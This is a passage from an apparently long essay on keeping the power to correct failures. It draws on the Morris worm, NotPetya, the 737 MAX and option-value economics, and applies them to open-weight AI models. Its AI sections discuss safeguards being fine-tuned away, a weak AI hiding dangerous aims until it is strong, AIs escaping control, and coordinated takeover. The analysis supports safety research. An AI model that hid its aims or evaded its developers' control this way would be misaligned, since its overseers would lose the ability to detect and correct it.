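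Morris expected shutdowns to limit the number of copies. A copy died when its computer was switched off, which typically happened every week or two. If other copies had tried to infect a machine seven times a week, the rule would have added about one copy a week, and shutdowns would have cleared them. But one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, the rule would have left about 32 extra copies on it by morning.

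Overloading also weakened the worm's check for other copies. Eichin and Rochlis (1989) explain in *With Microscope and Tweezers* that copies on a slow machine often ran out of time to detect each other. Even a copy that was due to quit kept trying to guess passwords before it did. As copies accumulated, the machine slowed further and more checks failed, while the extra copies attacked other computers. Morris had made the worm hard for others to stop and had not built in a way to stop it himself.

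### A warning that arrived too late

When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3.34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous message with three steps for keeping the worm out. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the message took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away. The delays in the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers* also add up to 26 hours, but the routing stamps it reproduces show the message arriving at 5.59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. By then most sites had already got rid of the worm.

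The Second Circuit blamed the delay of Sudduth's message on a clogged network. Eichin and Rochlis also blamed the defenders, many of whom had shut down their mail systems to keep the worm out. One of these systems was a relay on the message's route. The worm could also spread without using mail, so a site that shut down its mail could still be infected and could no longer receive emailed instructions for removing the worm.

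### How many computers, and who removed the worm

The Morris worm is usually estimated to have infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the Internet. Tom's Hardware's *37 years ago this week, the Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet* (2025) still gives the tenth as fact. The estimate comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening of the outbreak, in which two MIT managers said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000. *With Microscope and Tweezers* describes the 10 per cent as "a pure guess", but journalists applied it to the whole network.

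The worm could infect only two types of computer, and some sites had more of them than others. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found no official count of infected computers because no organisation was responsible for making one. It cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network and thought 1,000 to 3,000 was a more accurate figure. Spafford put the share of computers infected at under 5 per cent, which also implies fewer than 3,000.

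Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, published interim steps against the worm before dawn on Thursday and posted repairs for both software flaws that night. Others at Purdue University found that creating a directory with a particular name kept the worm off a machine. By Friday morning, teams at MIT and Berkeley had translated the worm back into readable code. By that evening, system managers had removed the worm from most sites, one at a time, although stray copies were still attacking machines in early December.

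They could do so because the worm had not damaged their files and almost everyone who had a copy wanted to remove it. They were also lucky that the worm was badly made. Eichin and Rochlis think it was noticed because it infected the same machines repeatedly, and experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while altering files.

### The founding of CERT

On 8 November about 50 people met to review the incident. They concluded that Unix experts had stopped the worm mainly through informal contacts with one another, and asked for a permanent crisis centre. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had founded the Internet's first network, created the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). Communications of the ACM dates CERT's creation to 14 November. Spafford says a separate break-in on 29 November prompted it, but the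 break-in may have prompted only the public announcement, which DARPA (1988) made in December.

CERT's coordination centre began with five people at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 outside specialists on call. It could make recommendations but had no authority to enforce them. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) lists it among several teams then offering a 24-hour service. The international association of such teams later grew to 313 members in 68 countries.

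Morris could not control the worm once he had released it, but the response to it left other people better able to correct the next one. During the attack, users who found the worm often did not know whom to tell. Afterwards, they had somewhere to report such programs. The law also became clearer. GAO had doubted whether the 1986 computer crime act covered every such case, but in 1991 the Second Circuit upheld Morris's conviction. It held that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to cause harm. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

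The incident did less to get repairs installed. More than a month later, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two flaws. Later that autumn, intruders used another known flaw to enter a computer at Mitre, a research organisation whose staff had repaired many of their machines but missed that one. Spafford later argued in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that the worm's lessons had gone largely unheeded.

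### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting the files on Windows computers and demanding payment to restore them. It used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in April, and the agency could not take it back. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

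Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the WannaCry worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, and he registered it to track the infections. He did not know that each new copy would shut down if the address answered. Registering it stopped most of the spread within hours, though files already encrypted stayed encrypted. Versions without the check soon appeared. Morris had programmed his worm to get round this kind of defence, but WannaCry's makers left in a check that an outsider could use against every copy at once.

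NotPetya, released on 27 June 2017, had no such switch. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the Russian oil company Rosneft. Researchers found that a file with a particular name, like the directory at Purdue, would protect a computer, but someone had to put it on each machine before the attack. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims who paid could not recover their files.

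The usual damage estimate of $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to the journalist Andy Greenberg for a 2018 article in *Wired*. The six company losses Greenberg listed add up to about $2.3 billion, so most of the total is hard to check.

Greenberg also described how Maersk nearly lost the means of rebuilding its network. The company had about 150 servers that recorded who could log in to what, each a backup for the others. NotPetya wiped them all except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack. This was a common-cause failure, because all the backups shared the same weakness.

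### Why nobody can recall model weights

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without contacting the developer. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted a link to them on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing the files directly between their computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies and download tools, but it could not retrieve the files people already had. That July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a fairly permissive licence.

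Once many people have copies of a file, a recall will probably fail even if each copy is very likely to be deleted. If 1,000 people hold copies and each copy independently has a 99 per cent chance of being found and deleted, the chance of deleting them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Anyone who still has a copy can make more. The real odds are worse, because the people who most want to misuse a model will also try hardest to keep it.

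People who have a copy of a model usually want to keep it, unlike those whose computers were infected with the Morris worm. The copy may also be on a private machine, with no outward sign that it exists. The developer of a hosted model, which users reach only through the developer's servers, can examine records of misuse and change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot change or withdraw the copies people already have.

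Some correction is still possible. Websites can stop hosting a faulty model, and the developer can publish a better version, which many users will adopt. Other people can protect whatever the model might help to attack, for example by repairing software or by having DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. But any old copy that its owner does not replace will still have the flaw or lack the safeguard.

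### How durable are the safeguards?

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large panel of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive tampering, but these are hard even to test. Qi and colleagues re-examined two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable safeguard fail.

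A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data. Their models resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a much more capable model that could infer some of what was missing.

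Developers can also test the worst case before they publish. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained one to be as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. It judged the resulting model less capable than its closed model o3, and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. This test is sensible while the developer can still decide against release, but outsiders will have years to find better methods than the developer thought of.

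### The dispute over open release

The people who fought the Morris worm faced a similar choice about what to publish. The MIT and Berkeley teams kept their reconstructed code private because they feared that someone would modify it and release a destructive version before sites had made repairs. Eichin and Rochlis instead published a detailed description of how the worm worked. But Spafford warned against restricting detailed technical information in general, arguing that this would not stop a determined attacker and would leave fewer people able to help.

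There was evidence for both views. Berkeley supplied its version of Unix with source code, the readable form of a program, so experienced managers could repair it themselves. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory had no source code for some of its other machines and had to wait for the manufacturer to repair them, and intruders broke in before it did. But GAO noted that each published repair also showed intruders where the hole was, so system managers had to install the repair before intruders could use the hole.

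Supporters of open weights argue that researchers can examine a model properly only if they have it, and that users should not depend on one company that can change or withdraw it. The experience of the subpostmasters, who could not inspect Horizon for themselves, supports the argument for outside scrutiny. But a developer can allow much of this scrutiny without publishing the weights, by giving independent researchers supervised access to them. The developer may then choose the researchers or end their access, however, as the Post Office did when it closed the working group overseeing Second Sight's cases.

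Another argument concerns marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and older open ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues used this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found too little research to measure the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. In July 2024, a US Commerce Department agency reached a similar view and advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them.

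The standard is reasonable for judging one release, but it can mislead over a series. If each of ten releases makes some kind of attack 2 per cent easier than the one before, each will look harmless compared with the last, yet together they make the attack about 22 per cent easier. Waiting also has some value because a developer that withholds weights can still publish them later, while publication cannot be undone. But delay also deprives researchers and firms of a model they would have used.

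How long the world has to prepare for a new capability depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag was about three months. The practical gap may be longer, because the estimate relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of models trained with the benchmarks in mind. Helen Toner, a policy researcher, has called this interval an "adaptation buffer", during which people can build defences before a capability spreads from a few closed models to wide availability. By comparison, WannaCry's victims had about two months to install Microsoft's repair before the attack.

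## Which kind of failure defeats learning from incidents?

Learning from incidents means investigating each failure and fixing its cause before carrying on, which aviation engineers call "fly-fix-fly". A failure's severity seldom prevents this, because a disaster tends to bring investigators, money and public attention. Failures that disable the capacity to correct prevent it more often, either because nobody records the failure or because it leaves no one able to try again.

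### How aviation learns from crashes

In 1912 a Flanders F4 monoplane stalled and fell from 200 feet at Brooklands aerodrome in England, killing the pilot and his passenger. A committee of the Royal Aero Club investigated and blamed the pilot. This was Britain's first recorded air accident investigation, according to the UK government's *Predicting and Preventing the Next Accident*.

Today, when an aircraft crashes, investigators recover the wreckage, read the flight recorders and work out what happened. Accidents almost always result from a series of events, according to the National Research Council's *Causes of Incidents and Accidents* (1998), so there are usually several points where a change could prevent a similar accident. Regulators then order a change to every aircraft of the type. According to Helicopters Magazine, much of the present system of rules and procedures consists of fixes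 devised after accidents.

US airlines had a major accident every 16 days on average between 1946 and 1950, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The foundation credits flight-recorder data with leading to devices such as an improved ground-proximity warning, which has nearly ended crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground.

Fly-fix-fly depends on five conditions:

- Someone notices the failure. Nobody overlooks a crashed airliner, but a false entry in a branch's accounts can pass for theft.
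- The investigators do not answer to whoever may be at fault. The Post Office investigated Horizon's shortfalls itself.
- The fix reaches every copy. A regulator can find and ground every airliner of a type, but Meta could not retrieve the LLaMA weights.
- Operation continues, so that someone can use the lesson. JPL knew within about a week what had probably gone wrong with Viking 1, but it had no lander left to correct.
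- The next case resembles the last. The Comet's cracked cabin taught designers something useful because later jets had pressurised cabins too.

People can easily misjudge whether the next case will resemble the last. In August 1993 NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer spacecraft three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past valves during the 11-month flight and reacted when the engine was about to fire. The designers had borrowed much of the hardware from Earth satellites, which use their engines soon after launch, so the satellites' good record was weak evidence that the valves would hold for 11 months.

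### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed how it handled when its nose was high, and had added software called MCAS to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down if a sensor showed it too high, but it relied on only one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

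After the first crash, fly-fix-fly started well. Searchers found the flight data recorder within days, and investigators soon suspected the sensor and the software. On 7 November the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a faulty sensor. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years of service, or one every three years, but the second crash came less than five months after the first.

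The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture", in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and the committee documented several cases in which they failed to tell the agency about possible safety problems. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

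The FAA erred partly because Boeing misled it, not only because of capture. Boeing withheld from the agency the result of a simulator test in which one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS fault. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2021, Boeing also admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A regulator with no ties to Boeing might have been just as badly misled.

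After the second crash, other regulators grounded the MAX before the FAA did. China grounded it on 11 March, the day after the crash, and Britain and the European Union did so on 12 March. That evening the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It grounded the MAX the next day, a few hours after Canada, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France to be read, although the aircraft was American-made. The European regulator later did its own review of the redesigned MAX and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

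Two similar crashes of a new model in five months gave the FAA more than a suspicion to act on, though it was reasonable to worry that a regulator acting on every suspicion would ground many sound aircraft. The foreign regulators deserve only partial credit, because they had largely accepted the FAA's original certification and had also let the MAX fly after the Lion Air crash. Their independence helped once 346 people had died and the pattern was clear.

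### Silent failures and terminal failures

A silent failure yields no lesson because it never enters the records that decision-makers use, even if some people know about it. The subpostmasters knew their accounts were wrong, but the Post Office recorded the false shortfalls as debts. Australia's tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so a successful challenge to a Robodebt demand gave later challengers almost nothing to rely on.

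Silent failures also make an organisation look safer than it is. Suppose two companies each have 100 failures a year, but one records 80 and the other records 10. The second company appears eight times as safe, but it has only 10 recorded failures to learn from. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes how a good safety record can make staff complacent, so that they gradually depart from written procedures. Most of these shortcuts cause no accident, so nobody investigates them until one does.

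A terminal failure leaves no later attempt in which people could apply what they learned from it. It may do little harm, as when JPL lost Viking 1, and people may fully understand it. Most such failures are terminal only for a particular project or group, but human extinction would be terminal for everyone.

When failures go unrecorded, someone can start keeping records, as Computer Weekly did for the subpostmasters, but no similar step can undo a terminal failure. The first problem can also lead to the second, if a fault goes unrecorded in many small incidents and then causes one that ends the process.

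### The chance of collecting ten lessons

Suppose that each incident ends the process with probability *q* and otherwise teaches one lesson. If the incidents are independent, the chance of collecting ten lessons is

(1 − *q*)¹⁰

This is 82 per cent if *q* is 0.02 and 11 per cent if *q* is 0.2. The average number of lessons before the end is (1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 49 in the first case and 4 in the second.

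Silent failures lower these odds, because people must live through more incidents to get each lesson. If they record only a fraction *s* of the incidents they survive, the chance of getting the next lesson before the process ends is

*s*(1 − *q*) / [*s*(1 − *q*) + *q*]

With *q* at 0.02 and *s* at 0.2, this is about 0.91. The chance of collecting ten lessons then falls from 82 to 38 per cent, although no single incident has become more dangerous.

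In practice *q* will also change over time, and a low starting value gives little protection if the risk grows faster than people learn to reduce it. If *q* starts at 0.2 but each lesson cuts it by 30 per cent, the chance of collecting ten lessons rises from 11 per cent to 50 per cent. If *q* starts at 0.02 but grows by half after each incident, perhaps because the system is becoming more powerful, the chance is only 4 per cent.

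### The historical cases compared

In this table, the delay runs from the first failure or warning until someone stopped the harm. Repairing the harm often took longer.

| Case | Link broken | Delay | What restored correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Attribution: nobody suspected the cabin | 3 months | A second crash, then tests by an outside laboratory |
| Viking 1 | Remedy: no command could reach the lander | Permanent | Nothing |
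| Morris worm | Remedy: its author had no way to stop it | 2 days at most sites | Programmers shared repairs and managers cleaned each machine |
| Horizon | Attribution and authority: the accusers held the records and brought the prosecutions | 20 years | A group action that obtained the records |
| Lysenkoism | Authority: the Soviet leadership protected Lysenko | About 30 years | The fall of his last patron |
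| Robodebt | Authority: officials hid legal advice and avoided a binding ruling | 5 years | Test cases brought by a legal aid service |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Authority: the highest court endorsed the harsh rule | Up to 14 years | A lawyer, reporters and two MPs; the court reversed itself |
| LLaMA weights | Remedy: nobody can reach every copy | Permanent for existing copies | Nothing |
| 737 MAX | Authority: the FAA let the aircraft fly | 4½ months | A second crash, then foreign regulators |

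The two air disasters killed hundreds of people, yet the aircraft stopped flying within months. The long delays came in cases where the failure harmed one person or household at a time, or where those at fault controlled the evidence or the appeals. In each case that was eventually corrected, much of the pressure came from outside the organisation responsible.

These cases are not a random sample, and aviation had investigators ready before either disaster, so the comparison cannot show that visible deaths shorten delays. The table also leaves out failures that are still undetected, which makes correction look more common than it is.

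### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed "trial without error", his name for the demand that nobody use a new technology until it is proven safe. He argued that people discover many dangers only by trying things, and that banning trials also means losing their benefits, some of which would have made people safer. He trusted resilience, the ability to recover from surprises, more than predicting every danger. A society that runs many small trials finds its errors while they are small and gets practice dealing with them.

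The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 1980 that trial and error suits only technologies whose errors are small and show themselves early, and that nuclear power was not one of them. According to *The History of System Safety*, trial and error was not good enough for aerospace and nuclear programmes that "had to be first-time safe", so engineers turned to methods for finding hazards in advance. Williams and Yampolskiy list redundancy, constant training (often in simulators) and limited use of trial and error among the habits of organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident.

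Wildavsky accepted prediction where people know a danger well and can prevent it. His argument is strong when *q* is low and people discover errors, as with most consumer products. It is weaker when nobody knows *q*, because a trial that looks small may be terminal, as the command to Viking 1 was. But his warning about bans still holds for dangerous technologies, because if a ban on small trials only delays the technology, the first trial may be a large one.

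### Yudkowsky's critical try

Writers on AI disagree about whether building a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be a critical try, with no second attempt if it failed. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, argues that it would. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, does not claim that earlier trials teach nothing. His complaint is that they may not teach enough. France learned a good deal from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its frontier. In 1940 the main German attack came through the Ardennes forest instead, and France fell before it could use the new lesson. (Historians often say in the Line's defence that it was meant to push the attack north, and did. The French error was to expect much slower progress through the Ardennes.)

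Yudkowsky argues that any method for keeping a superintelligence safe must come from experiments that people survive, which means experiments on AI too weak to overpower humanity. A weak AI that reasons well will see that it would lose a fight, so it may behave well even if its aims are dangerous. Its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how an AI strong enough to win would behave. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. If he is right, a dangerous aim would be a silent failure while the AI is weak and could cause a terminal failure once it is strong.

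A critical try is not necessarily likely to end in disaster. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water might be poisoned, but nobody needs to worry about that risk. People have also got hard things right the first time, such as landing on the Moon, after practising in similar enough conditions. The dispute therefore depends on how closely trials with weaker AI resemble the critical try with stronger AI.

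Yudkowsky thinks the gap must be wider than the one between NASA's test chambers and space, and adds that nobody understands the inside of an AI as well as NASA understood space. Both points are plausible. But researchers can run thousands of cheap trials on an AI, which NASA could not do with a spacecraft. Historical analogies are not enough to determine how much researchers will learn from those trials.

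### Learning from weaker AI

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that there will be a critical try, but he expects people to learn a lot before it. He points out that researchers can already build small examples of alignment failure, in which an AI's aims differ from what people intended. He thinks they can study deception in the same way, before any AI can deceive them with disastrous results. He also expects developers to keep training AI as its abilities gradually increase, so no method would have to keep working through a sudden jump from a weak system to a very strong one.

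But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and he expects nothing to force them to solve it until it is too late. Airlines, by contrast, have to fix an aircraft that keeps crashing because they cannot sell many tickets for it. Christiano thinks this difference makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

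Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, is more hopeful on this point. He has suggested that many commercial uses will require better alignment, since nobody can let an AI run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That gives companies a reason to fix the misbehaviour that customers notice, but less reason to look for dangerous aims in a product that works.

Commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, Marks described a series of rounds in which each new level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe. People can lower that probability by using weaker AIs to prepare, for example by doing safety research or strengthening the world's defences. The rounds end either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the danger from then on.

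This is the earlier calculation, except that *q* changes each round. If *q* were 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving ten rounds would be 1 in 11, and it would fall towards zero with more rounds. If *q* were 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance would be 55 per cent after ten rounds and would never drop below 50. Learning may therefore lower the risk each round and still be too slow. The number of rounds also matters. Another commenter objected that AIs would keep building more capable successors, so the danger might not end with the handover.

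Marks thinks he and Yudkowsky disagree about quantities, mainly how much the preparation would lower the risk. Nobody has measured this, and success with today's systems cannot settle it, because they disagree about how far such success would carry over to stronger systems.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith also asks which critical tries people could avoid. He considers four ways AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. A single AI might have this ability, or several might have it if they worked together. Many AIs might also seek power without coordinating and overwhelm people, either quickly or over a long time.

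He is most hopeful about preventing a single AI from gaining the advantage. People would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one system. But much of that strength would probably come from other AIs, which might be able to take over together. Blocking communication between them could stop them from coordinating, but they could still all seek power at about the same time for similar reasons, such as that a war had left people vulnerable.

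Learning from incidents is most likely to work in the slow version. If one AI escapes from its developer's control in January and another in July, people have six months to contain the first and prevent a repeat. But they can do this only if they notice the January escape, so the slow version is still dangerous if early failures go undetected.

The risk of an AI takeover depends heavily on how alike the AIs are. Suppose a takeover needs ten AIs to turn against people, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance that all ten will do so is 1 in 10 billion. But if there is a 1 per cent chance that they share a flaw that would turn them all against people, the risk is at least 1 per cent. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, may well share such flaws. Using several AIs to restrain one another is therefore much less safe than it looks if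 they all come from the same source.

### Could preventing small failures make the first large one worse?

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne assume that AI threatens humanity and argue that safety measures may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

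They apply the same reasoning to AI, counting as a failure any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. They assume that such a failure is certain to happen, that it will be worse the more powerful the AI is at the time, and that safety measures will postpone it until the AI is more powerful. On these assumptions, safety measures make the failure worse, so people should not take them if they should not do what they expect to make things worse.

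The argument depends heavily on the failure being certain. Suppose that a failure is certain without safety measures and does 10 units of harm, while with them it would do 30 units if it happened. The measures reduce the expected harm as long as they bring the chance of failure below one in three. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve enough, because it depends on fallible people and devices and gets harder to improve as it nears perfection. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a very large one certain. If the later failure would be terminal, though, its chance would have to be far below one in three.

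Cappelen and colleagues also consider the objection that people learn from failures. They reply that if their reasoning is right about one climb, it is right about every climb. This reply treats each climb as separate, but people who learn from a fall can change the odds of another. A fall that kills the climber also ends the series, so adding up the climbs leaves out the most important difference between a small fall and a large one.

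Aviation has faced a milder form of this problem. *"Free lessons" in aviation safety* (2004) notes that fewer accidents mean fewer chances to learn, and that success can lead people to ignore minor incidents. It proposes learning more from incidents that could have become accidents. A near miss can reveal the same fault as a crash, and the people involved survive to report it.

Some AI safety measures resemble the climber's chalk. A developer might train a model until its small, visible failures disappear, without removing their cause. Customers would then trust the model with more, and engineers would no longer see the incidents that might have led them to the fault. The argument is much weaker against measures that record small failures or give people a tested way to stop the system.

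## How much is it worth to keep the power to correct?

Building and testing a way to stop a system costs money, and holding a system back until people understand it means going without its benefits in the meantime. Whether either is worth doing depends on what people could learn later and what they could still change once they knew. Economists began to calculate this in 1974. Their main result, the irreversibility effect, is that under certain conditions the prospect of learning more favours choices that keep options open.

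### A road through a forest

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) asked when it makes sense to develop wild land if nobody can restore it afterwards. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) looked at a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners often replace an uncertain future benefit with its average, and both papers showed that this leads them to choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

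Suppose a government can build a permanent road through a forest now or later. Building now yields 15 in the first period. In the second period, the road yields −60 if the forest turns out to protect the city's water supply and 40 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average for the second period is −10, and building now is worth 15 − 10 = 5.

A government that waits gives up the 15. If it learns nothing while waiting, it will face the same average of −10, decide not to build and end up with 0, so building now is better. But if hydrologists settle the question by the second period, the government can build if the forest is expendable and not build otherwise. Waiting is then worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = 20, which is more than building now is worth.

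Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. Michael Hanemann defined it precisely in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) as the value of not acting now when the decision-maker can use later information, minus the value of not acting now when they cannot. Here that is 20 − 0 = 20. It can never be negative, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

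A planner who considers only averages will build the road, because building scores 5 and not building scores 0. Arrow and Fisher corrected this by charging the irreversible option a notional tax equal to the quasi-option value, which is 20 here. The road then scores 5 − 20 = −15, so the planner waits.

Quasi-option value is larger than the value of the hydrologists' information. Their answer is worth 15 because it raises the government's best result from 5 to 20. Quasi-option value instead compares waiting for the answer with waiting in ignorance, which is worth 0 and which the government would not have chosen.

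A large quasi-option value also doesn't mean that waiting is right. If the road yielded 35 in the first period, building now would be worth 25, while waiting would still be worth 20. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) repeated this point in *Quasi-Option Value* after another economist, Freeman, confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann later applied the method to a partly real case, a wild, perennial relative of maize that botanists had found in remote Mexican mountains. In *Option Value* (1989), they assumed a one-in-four chance that the plant would ever bring an economic benefit. On their numbers, the expected future benefit was $3.1 billion from developing the land and only $0.76 billion from preserving it, yet the quasi-option value was still $328 million. Since the land could also be developed later, developing it at once made sense only if the immediate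 benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $328 million.

### Losing the power to undo and losing the power to learn

Now suppose the government could remove the road and restore the forest at no cost once it knew the truth. Building now would yield 15 at first and then either 40 or 0, for an average total of 35. The table gives the value of each choice with and without the power to undo and the power to learn.

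| | Government can undo the road | Government cannot undo the road |
|---|---|---|
| **It learns the truth** | Build now: 35. Wait: 20 | Build now: 5. Wait: 20 |
| **It learns nothing** | Build now: 15. Wait: 0 | Build now: 5. Wait: 0 |

The power to undo is worth 35 − 5 = 30 to a government that will build now whatever happens. It is worth only 15 to a government that can wait, because waiting protects it from the worst outcome, though it gives up the first period's income.

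A government that can learn but cannot undo the road should wait before building. Waiting is worthless if the government will learn nothing. In that case, if it can undo the road, it should build it, collect the 15 and then remove it, because keeping it would lose 10 on average. If it cannot undo the road, it should still build it and accept the risk that the road turns out badly.

JPL lost the ability to undo its mistake with Viking 1, but it could still learn from it. For most of the Horizon affair, the Post Office had the opposite problem. It could have cancelled a false debt at any time, but it seldom found out which debts were false.

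Learning is seldom certain, so let λ be the probability that the truth comes out in time and reaches someone willing to use it. Waiting is then worth 20λ. If the road is permanent, building now is better than waiting when λ is below 0.25.

With the illustrative values used earlier for detection, attribution and authority (0.9, 0.8 and 0.9), λ is 0.65 and waiting is worth 13. If attribution falls to 0.05, λ drops to 0.04 and waiting is worth less than 1. An organisation that cannot learn therefore has little reason to wait, even though it is also the kind most likely to be wrong. But repairing attribution would raise its best result from 5 to 13, so it should be willing to give up as much as 8 to make the repair before it builds anything.

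These figures cover a single decision. A failure that destroys both powers lowers the value of every similar decision afterwards from 35 to 5. Even if the failure does no immediate harm, the expected loss over ten such decisions is 300, five times the worst second-period loss from one road.

### When people can learn only by acting

The hydrologists could study the forest without anyone building a road. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. With dependent learning, the action produces the information. Their example is oil off the California coast, where people must drill exploratory wells to be sure that a geological structure holds commercial quantities. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger.

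Suppose the government can learn about the water supply only by building, but a tenth of the road is enough. The short road yields 1.5 in the first period. If the forest is expendable, the government completes the road and gets 40. If not, it is stuck with a loss of 6. The trial is worth 1.5 + 20 − 3 = 18.5, far more than building the whole road (5) or never building (0). Wildavsky's preference for many small trials rests on this kind of arithmetic.

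The trial works only if a tenth of the road does about a tenth of the damage. If even a short road would ruin the water supply and do the full 60 in damage, the trial is worth 1.5 + 20 − 30 = −8.5, and the government should not run it.

Sometimes people can choose a safer experiment. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* considers sceptics who doubt that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Either raising or cutting emissions would help to show whether they are right, but an increase is hard to reverse. The paper concludes that even a sceptic has a reason to cut emissions, because cutting is the better test.

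Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was the more common case in environmental decisions. Biologists can test a wild plant for medicinal properties without clearing its habitat, and clearing it teaches them nothing about the plant. How far this holds for technologies depends on whether their dangers show up in a laboratory or only in use.

### Epstein's condition

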